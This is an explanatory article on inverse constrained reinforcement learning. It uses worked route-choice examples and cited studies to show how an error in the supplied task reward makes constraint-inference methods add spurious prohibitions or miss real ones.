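# How errors in the supplied task reward corrupt inferred safety constraints

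## Inferring prohibitions from what a demonstrator avoids

Constraint inference uses machine learning to work out which rules an agent was obeying, based on a record of its behaviour. In the research literature it is usually called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The methods need a set of demonstrations, which are recorded runs by a human or artificial agent that researchers assume respected the unknown rules. They also need a task reward, which is a numerical statement of what the agent was trying to achieve. Where the demonstrator passed up behaviour that the reward rates highly, the method infers a prohibition. If the reward misdescribes what the demonstrator wanted, the method will therefore infer prohibitions that do not exist and miss some that do.

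The methods appeal to researchers because many rules are hard to write down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) gives the example of human drivers, who set an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars based on traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social norms. Recordings of careful drivers might reveal these numbers, which no manual contains.

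### States, actions, rewards and constraints

Researchers in this field describe a task as a Markov decision process, a model of choice made step by step. At each step the agent is in a state (for a driver, say, a particular junction at a particular speed) and picks an action, such as turning left. The state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state. They also earn a reward, written r(s, a), which is just a number. A policy π is the agent's way of choosing: for every state it gives the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the usual measure of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

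J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest J.

That model has no prohibitions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a non-negative cost function c(s, a) and a threshold α. The agent must find the policy with the largest J(π) among those whose expected accumulated cost, E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ], is at most α. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the value of α determines whether the constraint is a ban or a cap. If α is zero, the agent may never take a step that carries any cost, so the constraint is a ban. If α is above zero, the agent may take costly steps as long as the expected total stays within the cap. For example, closing a road to cars is a ban, while letting a delivery driver cut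 through a residential street occasionally, provided the average stays low, is a cap.

Much of the work on constraint inference deals with bans. Anwar and colleagues consider only bans, reasoning that safety rules and physical laws often take that form. Other work deals with caps. For example, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with caps and presents a method that needs no reward.

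A constraint can be a physical limit as well as a legal or moral rule. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a given road, the law may limit speed to 100 km/h, and a given engine may manage only 4 m/s². A recording of the car would show the legal limit and the mechanical one in the same way, as high values that never occur.

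### The inference rule

Suppose two roads lead from a driver's home to work. The quarry road takes 20 minutes and the ridge road takes 26, but the driver takes the ridge road every day. An observer who believes that the driver wants only to save time would naturally infer that the quarry road is closed to this driver.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds a method on the idea that if a demonstrator passes up an available course of action that would have earned more reward, it was probably forbidden. The method assumes that the demonstration is safe and the best the demonstrator could do. It then considers every trajectory that would have earned more reward while obeying the known rules, which are the physics of the system, the limits of its controls, and the same start and destination. Each of those trajectories must break some unknown rule, or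 the demonstrator would have taken one of them. The learner does not need to know why a trajectory is forbidden. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon in which the expert takes the longer of two routes because a lion occupies the lower bridge. A learner can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing what a lion is.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove that if a short detour from the demonstrated path scores higher than the demonstrated stretch, counting the best permitted continuation afterwards, then at least one step of the detour breaks a rule. If no step did, the demonstrator could have taken the detour, continued in the best permitted way and earned more reward than the demonstration did, which contradicts the premise that the demonstration was the best permitted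 trajectory. The argument does not identify which step breaks a rule. The lemma also assumes a perfect demonstrator, exact knowledge of how actions change the state and an exact value for the continuation, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice.

The proof also assumes that the reward the demonstrator maximised is the same as the reward used to score the detour. This assumption is easy to miss because a single symbol, r, stands for both. If the two rewards differ, the contradiction disappears. The demonstrator may have declined the detour simply because it was worse under the reward they were maximising.

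The reward also determines which unvisited states suggest a prohibition. A demonstrator leaves most possible states unvisited, and most of those are permitted. Scobee and Sastry note that a method free to choose any set of prohibitions would forbid everything absent from the demonstrations, since that explains the data best. They instead add prohibitions one at a time, starting with those that most increase the probability of the demonstrations, and stop when the gain becomes small. Under this method, an unvisited shortcut is stronger evidence of a prohibition than an unvisited state that leads nowhere useful.

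### Why researchers supply a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers rewards from behaviour, but behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique reward. As Scobee and Sastry remark, every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. Unknown constraints add to the ambiguity, because the same demonstrations fit many combinations of a reward and a set of constraints. The field's standard way to narrow the possibilities is to fix the reward in advance, and *Benchmarking Constraint Inference* explicitly gives this reason for doing so.

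Anwar and colleagues add the practical argument that most objectives have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first half is often easy to write down. For example, "reach the destination quickly" takes one line of code, but the list of things a decent driver never does on the way has no obvious end, so it makes sense for a person to specify the task and for demonstrations to supply the prohibitions. This division of labour is plausible, but the claim that the first half is easy rests on examples, and the evidence on drivers below counts against it.

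Constraints inferred on one task can also be transferred to limit behaviour on another. Chou and colleagues want rules that hold whatever the task, such as "keep away from the scene of the accident". They argue that treating such a rule as a penalty inside the reward makes it unclear whether the demonstrator was avoiding the penalty or pursuing the real objective. They therefore assume that the objective is known.

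*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how a ban differs from a penalty. The shortest path earns 10 and the second shortest earns 9, yet the demonstrator always takes the second. Either a ban on the shortest path or a penalty slightly larger than 1 would explain this. A penalty of 1.5, for example, lowers the shortest path's reward to 8.5. If the task then changes so that the second path earns only 8, an agent with the penalty returns to the shortest path, while an agent with the ban still avoids it. A designer wants this persistence if the ban is real, but if the ban came from a faulty reward, the agent will keep refusing a good route even on unrelated tasks.

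It is still common to assume that the reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the problem as finding the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assume that the learner sees the rewards but not the constraints or costs. Zhang and colleagues say this assumption is standard in their branch of the field and list it among the limitations of their own method. Others object more strongly. Lindner and colleagues call known rewards "often unrealistic", and Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the assumption as problematic whenever the data come from a mixed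 population.

### Reward error and its two failures

The *supplied reward* is the reward that the method receives and treats as the demonstrator's objective. The *demonstrator's reward* is the reward that the demonstrator was actually pursuing, leaving aside any constraints. The *reward error* is the supplied reward minus the demonstrator's reward, so it is positive where the supplied reward is too high and negative where it is too low.

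The example of the two roads shows the effect of each sign. In all three rows of the table, the driver takes the ridge road every day. Rewards are minutes lost, written as negative numbers, and the supplied reward for the ridge road is the same as the demonstrator's.

| Situation | Driver's reward, quarry / ridge | Supplied reward, quarry / ridge | Error on quarry road | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
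| The quarry road is closed; the driver cares only about time | −20 / −26 | −20 / −26 | 0 | Ban, correctly |
| The quarry road is open; the driver hates its lorries as much as 8 extra minutes | −28 / −26 | −20 / −26 | +8 | Ban, wrongly |
| The quarry road is closed; the supplied reward deducts 8 for lorries that the driver does not mind | −20 / −26 | −28 / −26 | −8 | No ban, wrongly |

In the second row, the supplied reward overvalues the quarry road, so the method interprets the demonstrator's ordinary dislike of the road as obedience to a rule. It therefore infers a spurious constraint, a prohibition on something that is allowed. In the third row, the supplied reward undervalues the road, and the method interprets obedience as lack of interest. This produces a missed constraint, a real prohibition that the method fails to infer. The three cases can't be told apart from the recordings, and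 more recordings of the same commute would not help.

The general condition follows directly from the rule. Write r for the driver's total reward on a road and e for the total reward error there. The rule infers a ban on the quarry road when

[ r(quarry) − r(ridge) ] + [ e(quarry) − e(ridge) ] > 0.

The first bracket is the driver's real preference and the second is the contribution of the error. A spurious constraint appears when the driver really prefers the ridge road but the error outweighs that preference. A missed constraint appears when the driver would have preferred the quarry road, had it been open, but the error cancels or reverses that preference. Only the difference between the two errors matters, so "too generous" always means too generous relative to what the demonstrator did. For example, leaving out the driver's fondness for the view from the ridge (an error of −8 on the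 road taken) has the same effect as leaving out the lorries (+8 on the road avoided).

Published experiments contain both kinds of failure, but they seldom isolate the reward as the cause. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a 9-by-9 grid where the agent had to take a short path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. One of the true rules banned diagonal moves up and to the left. The method never found this rule because an agent heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. The reward was correct here, but a reward that undervalues a tempting action creates the same situation by making that action look as pointless as the diagonal move.

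The threshold for accepting a new constraint can also produce spurious ones. Shah and colleagues warn that if it is too low, their algorithm marks permitted tiles as forbidden when the experts merely disliked them, and that if it is too high, the algorithm misses tiles that really are forbidden. In their grid experiment, it marked several harmless tiles as forbidden, which they attribute to limited data, since neither type of expert had happened to visit those tiles. A spurious constraint is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of a faulty reward.

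### Where the errors come from

The most obvious source of error in the supplied reward is a preference that nobody wrote down. Shah and colleagues mention drivers who choose a longer route for its scenery, and Lindner and colleagues treat differences in route and driving style as different unknown rewards under shared rules of the road. If a method is given a single reward for all these drivers, that reward will be wrong for most of them.

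The simplified proxy is a closely related case. Scobee and Sastry suggest "minimize time to the goal" or "minimize energy usage" as suitable rewards for a generic model. Some evidence shows how well the first fits drivers. For *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) put GPS devices in the cars of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents for up to 13 weeks and compared their routes with the fastest ones available. About 34% of all trips followed the fastest route exactly. Among commutes, which are longer and leave more room for choice, the figure was 13.5%. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* found that about 28% of routes matched the shortest path exactly.

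With travel time as the supplied reward, applying the inference rule literally to the Minneapolis data would imply a hidden prohibition on roughly two trips in three. This figure overstates the practical danger, because the chosen route took less than 30 seconds extra on about half of the trips and less than five minutes extra on almost 90%. A method with some tolerance would ignore most of these discrepancies. The longer detours on the remaining tenth are harder to dismiss. Zhu and Levinson suggest that these drivers may be dropping off a child, stopping for coffee or enjoying some other feature of the road, and they cite earlier work showing that motorists care about tolls, traffic lights, reliability and aesthetics. Motorists also misjudge travel times, which is the demonstrator's mistake rather than an error in the reward but leads to the same kind of false inference.

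Sometimes researchers learn the reward from other data instead of writing it by hand. Scobee and Sastry studied 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They estimated a reward from earlier walkers who crossed the same space when it was empty, then looked for prohibitions that would explain the volunteers' paths. The method found the obstacle but also inferred three spurious prohibitions, and it is unclear whether the estimated reward caused them. This design can go wrong if the earlier walkers had different habits, or if the estimate is poor in places they rarely went.

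Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing the exact reward with a neural network trained to predict its values. They then trained simulated robots under the constraints their method inferred. The number of rule-breaking steps rose on all five tasks. In one task, where a running robot was barred from part of its track, rule-breaking steps rose from about 54 to about 134 per 1,000.

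The last source of error is a safety penalty already included in the supplied reward. An engineer tuning a driving reward by hand may have subtracted points for tailgating. Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar automatically, because when the demonstrator was under a constraint, the reward that best explains the behaviour tends to absorb it. In the notation of Liu and colleagues' survey, the result is r − λc, the task reward minus a weighted cost. If a constraint-inference method is given this as its reward, the reward error is −λc, which is zero for permitted behaviour and negative for exactly the behaviour that the rule forbids. The supplied reward then fully explains the demonstrator's caution, so the method need not infer a prohibition to account for it. This does little harm while the agent keeps the same task and the same penalised reward. But the inferred constraints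 omit the rule against tailgating, so they don't prevent it when someone applies them to a new task whose reward lacks the penalty.

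## How a wrong reward changes the most likely constraint

The two-road rule gives only a yes or no answer. Scobee and Sastry instead assign a probability to every course of action, so we can calculate how large a reward error must be to change the inferred constraints. Anwar and colleagues later based their neural-network version on this method's objective, and Shah and colleagues still use its way of adding constraints one by one.

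### How the method picks a constraint

The method models the demonstrator as someone who usually chooses well but not always. Each trajectory ξ has a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory the known rules allow, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. An extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. This factor would need to be larger for a more careful demonstrator and smaller for a more careless one. Scobee and Sastry leave this adjustment out of their formulas by assuming the supplied reward already has the right scale.

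A set of constraints C removes the trajectories that break it, so the sum shrinks to Z(C), taken over the trajectories that remain. The probability of N independent demonstrations is then

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

as long as none of them breaks C. If one does, the probability is zero. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraint sets as equally plausible beforehand, so the most probable set is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. The top line of the fraction is the same for every set that permits the demonstrations. As *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) explains, such sets only rescale one constant by 1/Z, so the best of them is whichever has the smallest Z.

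Z falls furthest when a constraint removes the trajectories that the model considers most probable. The search therefore comes down to finding the constraint that removes the largest expected share of trajectories without removing any demonstration. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does this in a loop:

1. Start with no inferred constraints. The candidates are bans on a single state, a single action or a single feature, where a feature is some measured property of a step.
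2. Use the supplied reward to compute, for each candidate, the share of expected trajectories that would break it at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks.
4. Add the remaining candidate with the largest share, recompute the probabilities with that ban in place, and repeat.
5. Stop when the best remaining candidate improves the fit by no more than a set threshold.

Adding bans one at a time avoids checking every combination, whose number grows exponentially. Scobee and Sastry prove that two bans chosen this way remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove, and that the guarantee never drops below about 63% however many bans the loop adds. But this probability is calculated from the supplied reward. If that reward is wrong, the chosen bans are still provably close to the best ones under the wrong reward, but not necessarily under the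 true one.

The demonstrations determine only which constraints are possible, and the supplied reward alone determines how those constraints rank. A single demonstration that violates a real constraint rules it out, even if the reward is correct.

### What the threshold lets through

The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted distribution of trajectories differs from the distribution in the demonstrations. It is zero when the two match exactly. Scobee and Sastry chose it because the raw probability of a set of demonstrations shrinks as the set grows, while the KL divergence depends only on the proportion of each trajectory in the set. They used a threshold of 0.1.

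The formulas above show what that number means. The log-likelihood per demonstration is the average reward of the demonstrations minus ln Z. A ban that removes an expected share P of trajectories, and no demonstrations, leaves the average reward alone and multiplies Z by (1 − P). The log-likelihood per demonstration therefore rises by

gain = −ln(1 − P)

and the KL divergence falls by exactly the same amount. A gain of more than 0.1 requires P to exceed 1 − e^(−0.1), which is about 9.5%. So the method will accept any ban that removes more than about 9.5% of the expected trajectories and none of the demonstrated ones.

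The same arithmetic applies when actions have random outcomes. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) replace the surviving share 1 − P with a ratio F, computed backwards from the end of the task, and pick the ban with the smallest F. The gain is then −ln F. They still take the task reward as given.

With the right reward, the threshold offers some protection against spurious constraints. If a permitted route has an expected share of exactly 9.5%, the chance that N demonstrations all miss it is e^(−0.1N), which is 61% for 5 demonstrations, 14% for 20 and 0.7% for 50. Routes with larger shares are even less likely to be missed. With enough demonstrations, a popular permitted route will almost always appear in them, and the filter will then prevent it from being inferred as forbidden.

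A wrong reward breaks this protection. The supplied reward determines the share that counts towards a ban, but the demonstrator's reward determines how likely the route is to appear in the demonstrations. If a route is popular under the supplied reward but rare under the demonstrator's, it is likely to be both missing from the demonstrations and banned.

### An example with four routes

Suppose a driver can take four routes. Route A would be the best, but it is off limits. Route D is allowed, but the driver dislikes it. The table gives the driver's reward for each route and the share the model predicts when the supplied reward is correct.

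| Route | Demonstrator's reward | Expected share, no bans | Expected share after banning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (forbidden) | 3 | 65.7% | – |
| B | 2 | 24.2% | 70.5% |
| C | 1 | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| D (allowed, disliked) | −1 | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The last column also describes what the driver does, since the driver obeys the ban on A. Twenty demonstrations will almost certainly include both B and C, which leaves A and D as the only possible bans. Banning A yields a gain of 1.07, far above the threshold. The loop then tests D, whose 3.5% share yields a gain of only 0.036, so it stops with the ban on A, the one real constraint, as the only constraint inferred.

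Now suppose the supplied reward for D is 3 instead of −1, perhaps because its designer counted only travel time and D is quick but unpleasant. Routes A and D then tie at 40% each. The loop bans A, which raises D's expected share to 66.5%. If no demonstration used D, the method bans it too, for a gain of 1.09. The driver takes D about 3.5% of the time, so the chance that none of 20 demonstrations uses D, leading the method to infer this spurious constraint, is 0.965²⁰, or about 49%.

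Nothing in the finished model shows that an error occurred. If the 20 demonstrations consist of 15 trips on B and 5 on C, the KL divergence is about 0.001 after the spurious ban, compared with 0.037 under the correct reward and only the correct ban. The wrong model fits slightly better because it rules out a route that happened not to appear in the demonstrations.

The misfit becomes visible only when the filter prevents a ban on a route that appears in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain 14 trips on B, 5 on C and 1 on D, the method can't ban D, yet it still predicts D for two thirds of trips. The KL divergence stays at 0.86, compared with 0.003 under the correct reward. A user could treat such a large divergence as a sign that the reward may be wrong. The loop stops anyway, because its threshold applies to the improvement from the next ban, not to the remaining misfit.

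The opposite error can make the loop miss the real ban. Suppose the supplied reward for A is −1 instead of 3, and the others are correct. This could happen if a designer had already subtracted a penalty for using A. The expected share of A falls to 3.4%, banning it would yield a gain of only 0.035, and the loop stops without adding any constraint. The model predicts B on 68% of trips, C on 25%, and A and D on 3.4% each, which is very close to the driver's real habits (a KL divergence of 0.035). The result predicts this driver's choices on this commute well, but it provides no constraints to carry over to another task.

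In the formula for P(ξ), banning a trajectory has the same effect as setting its reward to minus infinity. The method holds the supplied reward fixed, so it can correct an overestimate of D's probability only by banning D. The ban lowers that probability from 66.5% to zero, overshooting the true value of 3.5%.

### How large an error it takes

Errors of four points make the example vivid, but much smaller ones are enough. The exact size follows from writing a route's expected share p as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a route with supplied reward r,

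ln( p / (1 − p) ) = r − ln Z_rest

where Z_rest is the sum of exp(R) over all the other routes still allowed. An error of e on one route therefore shifts its log-odds by exactly e.

A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a share of 9.5%, or log-odds of −2.25. After the ban on A, route D has log-odds of −3.31, so an error of about +1.1 is enough to make the method ban D as well. Route A starts at +0.65, so an error of about −2.9 is enough to make the method miss the ban on A. In this example, it takes a much smaller error to add a false constraint than to miss a real one.

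That imbalance depends on the threshold. Shah and colleagues say established practice supports a range of 0.01 to 2, and they tested 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2. These values and Scobee and Sastry's 0.1 have the following effects on the four routes.

| Threshold | Smallest share it bans | Error on D that creates a spurious ban | Error on A that hides the real ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | none needed | −5.3 |
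| 0.05 | 4.9% | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | +1.1 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | 39% | +2.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 86% | +6.3 | none needed |

"None needed" means that the failure occurs even with a correct reward (for D, provided that no demonstration used it). At a threshold of 2, the loop never bans A, so D has to reach a share of 86% while A is still allowed, which takes a larger error. In the rows where both failures need an error, the two error sizes add up to about 4, the distance between the log-odds of A and D. Changing the threshold shifts tolerance from one failure to the other, but only a wider gap between what the driver finds tempting and what the driver dislikes would increase the total.

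Because R is a total over a whole trajectory, small per-step errors can add up to an error of 1.1, even when rewards run only from −1 to 3. For example, an error of 0.1 per step adds up to 1.1 over an 11-step route, ignoring discounting. Long tasks therefore need more precise per-step rewards than short ones.

In practice, most candidates are states or features that many trajectories share, and P is then the combined probability of those trajectories. The method would not ban three separate routes with a probability of 4% each, but if all three cross a bridge that no demonstration crosses, the bridge has a probability of 12% and the method bans it. If every trajectory over the bridge has the same total error, the bridge's log-odds shift by that amount. If the errors differ, the shift is the logarithm of the average of exp(error), which gives the largest errors the most weight. One badly overrated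 route can therefore be enough to get the bridge banned for every route that crosses it.

A reward on the wrong scale also causes errors, even if it ranks every route correctly. If all four rewards in the example are halved, to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the loop still bans A first, but D's share afterwards is 12.2% instead of 3.5%, and the method bans D if no demonstration used it. Halving the rewards would change nothing for a demonstrator who always takes the best permitted route. Here it makes the model overestimate how often the driver would choose low-reward routes, so the driver's consistency in avoiding D looks like obedience to a rule.

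### Why more demonstrations help with only one of the failures

More demonstrations could not help in the two-road example, because that driver never took the quarry road. The driver in the four-route example sometimes takes D, so the probability that D stays unseen falls from 49% with 20 demonstrations to 17% with 50 and 3% with 100.

How much this helps depends on how strongly the driver dislikes the route. If the driver's reward for D were −4, the driver would take it about once in 550 trips, and a set of 100 demonstrations would have an 83% chance of not including it. With a supplied reward of 3, the method would still ban D. The data are slowest to correct the errors that a designer most needs them to correct, where the demonstrator strongly dislikes something that the supplied reward rates highly.

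Extra demonstrations do not help detect the hidden ban on A under this stopping rule, because the gain per demonstration stays at 0.035 whether there are 20 demonstrations or 20,000. The total evidence does grow with more demonstrations. If a model predicts A on 3.4% of trips, the chance that A would be absent from 200 trips is only about one in a thousand. But the rule uses the average gain per demonstration, which does not grow with the total. Scobee and Sastry had a good reason for making the criterion independent of the number of demonstrations, but it means that a real ban on something with a small expected share of trips goes undetected however much data there is.

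### Results on grids

Scobee and Sastry's main simulated test used the 9-by-9 grid described earlier. The reward was the negative of the distance travelled, and the simulated agents pursued that same reward, so the reward error was zero. Besides position and direction of movement, the grid had two features, labelled green and blue, that certain squares produced. From 100 demonstrations, the method selected a feature constraint first, then an action constraint, then state constraints. All six selections matched real rules.

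They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging 10 random draws for each setting. The false-positive rate, the fraction of inferred constraints that are not real, was higher with lower thresholds and decreased with more demonstrations, as the e^(−0.1N) calculation suggests. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method matched the demonstrations very closely but inferred many false constraints. They judged a threshold of 0.1 to be a good balance. Because the reward was correct throughout, these rates are a baseline for the error to expect from limited data alone. They don't show how quickly the false-positive rate rises as the reward gets worse.

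McPherson and colleagues found the same kind of background error in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. They used 100 demonstrations from a simulated agent minimising distance, again with the correct reward. The first few inferred constraints raised the likelihood sharply, and later ones raised it less. The fifth was still real, but the sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. The method also missed some real constraints outside that area. Here, a small gain in likelihood was a useful sign that a constraint might be false. In the four-route example, however, banning D raised the likelihood at least as much as banning A, so a reward error can produce false constraints that lack this sign.

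### People walking round an obstacle

The test with human data is harder to interpret because nobody knows the walkers' true reward. In this study of 16 volunteers, described earlier, Scobee and Sastry learned the reward from walks through the empty space. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and allowed the method to infer only bans on squares, and three of the constraints it inferred were spurious.

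The method marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but these were enough to make visits to any part of the obstacle unlikely. Scobee and Sastry mention the three spurious squares only in passing, noting that a lower threshold would capture more of the obstacle but might also add more such mistakes.

Scobee (2020) examines the three squares more closely in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Adding the inferred bans shifted more of the model's expected paths to the left of the obstacle, and its predictions matched the volunteers better than predictions based on the obstacle's true outline. Scobee concludes that the algorithm worked as designed and that some "unmodeled bias" may have influenced how people walked.

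This resembles the four-route example, where a spurious ban on D improved the fit. If the volunteers preferred the left side and the learned reward lacked that preference, the bans on the three squares would be due to reward error. But Scobee does not identify the bias, and there are other possible explanations. With 16 walkers, some free squares might go unvisited by chance, and people may misjudge distances near an obstacle without preferring one side. One could separate these possibilities by adding a preference for the left to the reward and checking whether the three bans disappear.

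### One reward for two kinds of expert

An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to changing only the reward. Their algorithm learns the rewards as well as the constraints, and it can sort demonstrators into groups with different rewards. They generated demonstrations from two simulated experts, one whose reward favored crossing grass and one whose reward favored crossing rocks, and pooled the demonstrations without labeling them by expert. On each of 50 random datasets, they ran the algorithm once with two rewards and once with a single reward for everyone.

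A single reward has to be wrong for at least one of the experts, but it made the inferred constraints only slightly less accurate. On average, 85.7% of the inferred constraints were real with one reward, compared with 86.9% with two. The algorithm found 93.5% of the real constraints with one reward and 95.5% with two. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations across datasets, which ranged from 11 to 18 percentage points. Shah and colleagues say only that the effect on constraints was in the expected direction, although they found that two rewards explained the paths better by a statistically significant margin.

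This is a mild test because the algorithm fitted the single reward to the demonstrations. Fitting produces a compromise between the two experts and gives no reason to assign a high reward to something they both avoid, whereas a reward written in advance might do so. On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues also compared their algorithm with the version of maximum likelihood constraint inference that takes the reward as known. The known-reward version had a mean squared error of 0.25 on the constraints, against 0.027 for theirs. Grouping the experts probably doesn't explain the gap, since the single-reward version of their own algorithm also had an error of about 0.027 in the pooled test. Learning the reward is a plausible explanation, but the two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the reward.

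## How a learned penalty absorbs the reward error

Maximum likelihood inference can correct an overrated route only by banning it, which overcorrects. Many newer methods instead learn a penalty, an adjustable amount that they subtract from the supplied reward. A penalty can cancel a reward error exactly. This improves the fit to the demonstrations but leaves the error in what the method reports as a constraint.

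### Inference as a game

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) sets up constraint inference as a game between two parts of one program. The policy player looks for the policy with the most supplied reward minus a weighted cost. The constraint player then picks the cost function that best separates this policy from the demonstrator, one that is high where the policy goes and low where the demonstrator goes. For the commuter with two roads, the policy player would start with the quarry road, the constraint player would put a cost there because the driver never uses it, and the policy player would switch to the ridge road.

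Write J(π, f) for the average total of any quantity f that policy π collects, and πE for the demonstrator's policy. The single-task problem is to find the policy π with the smallest

J(πE, r) − J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(πE, c) for every candidate cost c.

In other words, the learner should earn as much as it can while being at least as safe as the demonstrator under every cost that might be the true one. A weight λ turns the limit into a penalty, and the problem becomes

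max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(πE, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

For a given penalty λc, the inner minimum measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the penalised reward. It is zero if the demonstrator is already optimal and negative otherwise. The constraint player is therefore searching for a penalty that makes the demonstrator look optimal. The algorithm works in rounds:

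1. Start with some cost function c.
2. Train a policy on r − λc, raising λ while the policy incurs more cost than the demonstrator and lowering it when the policy incurs less.
3. Choose a new c that best separates all the policies trained so far from the demonstrator, with an extra term that stops c from swinging too far between rounds.
4. Repeat, and keep the cost function that performs best on validation data.

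*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the multi-task version of this formulation to look for one constraint shared by several tasks. The r in the game is always the supplied reward.

### The penalty that explains the demonstrator

Call the supplied reward r_sup and the demonstrator's reward r_dem, so that the reward error is e = r_sup − r_dem. Suppose the demonstrator acts as though maximising r_dem − p*, where p* is the true penalty. A learned penalty p reproduces that behaviour under the supplied reward if

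r_sup − p = r_dem − p*

and substituting r_sup = r_dem + e gives

p = p* + e.

The learned penalty is the true penalty plus the reward error. In the game, this penalty brings the inner minimum to zero, so the constraint player has no better choice.

The derivation assumes that an agent obeying a constraint behaves like one maximising its reward minus a penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* under two conditions. Slater's condition must hold, which roughly means that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin, and the agent's objective must include a term, such as a bonus for acting somewhat randomly, that leaves only one optimal policy. Without that term, the constrained agent's policy is still optimal under the penalised reward, but other policies may be too. A strict ban leaves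 no margin, so it corresponds to a penalty large enough to outweigh any gain from breaking it.

The same sum follows from results in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth. They show that the separate weight λ is redundant if multiplying a candidate cost by any positive number gives another candidate. They then prove that, for costs and rewards built linearly from the same fixed features, constraint inference is inverse reinforcement learning with every candidate shifted by the supplied reward. The learned cost is therefore the supplied reward minus a reward that explains the demonstrator. If the explaining reward is r_dem − p*, the learned cost is again p* + e.

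Suppose the driver in the four-route example now treats A as carrying a penalty of 4 rather than an absolute ban. The driver then values A at 3 − 4 = −1 and takes it on about 3.4% of trips, the same as D.

| Route | Driver's reward | True penalty | Learned penalty, correct reward | Learned penalty, D overrated by 4 | Learned penalty, A underrated by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
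| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Overrating D creates a spurious penalty on D exactly as large as the real one on A. Underrating A cancels the real penalty. In all three cases, the penalised reward is the same and the predicted behaviour matches the driver's true habits exactly. When the earlier method could not ban D, a large KL divergence remained as a possible warning, but here the learned penalty removes that divergence.

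One round of the game is enough to produce these numbers. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the best possible classifier gives each state a penalty equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visits to the demonstrator's. The same formula can be applied to whole routes. When D is overrated, a learner with no penalties yet takes A and D on 40% of trips each, B on 15% and C on 5%, while the driver takes A and D on 3.4% each, B on 68% and C on 25%. The resulting penalties are 2.47 for A and D and −1.53 for B and C, a gap of exactly 4. Because A and D get the same penalty, the classifier can't distinguish the forbidden route from the unpleasant one.

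### Limits on what a penalty can absorb

Many programs do not allow negative costs. Kim and colleagues' theory allows costs from −1 to 1, but their implementation limits them to between 0 and 1. Hugessen and colleagues recommend positive costs because a learned constraint should only discourage behaviour. Without negative costs, a learned penalty can still absorb any positive reward error, but it can absorb a negative one only where the true penalty is large enough to offset it.

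Suppose the supplied reward underrates C, a permitted route, by 4. By the identity, C's penalty should be −4, which is a bonus. Since only differences between routes affect the driver's choice, a method that can't give bonuses can get the same result by adding 4 to every route's penalty, which gives 8 on A, 4 on B, 0 on C and 4 on D. It would then penalise B, the driver's favourite route, because the designer underrated C. Hugessen and colleagues' preferred variant discourages this by adding a term that counts against any penalty on the demonstrator's own trajectories. With that term, the learner would tend to leave B unpenalised and use C too rarely.

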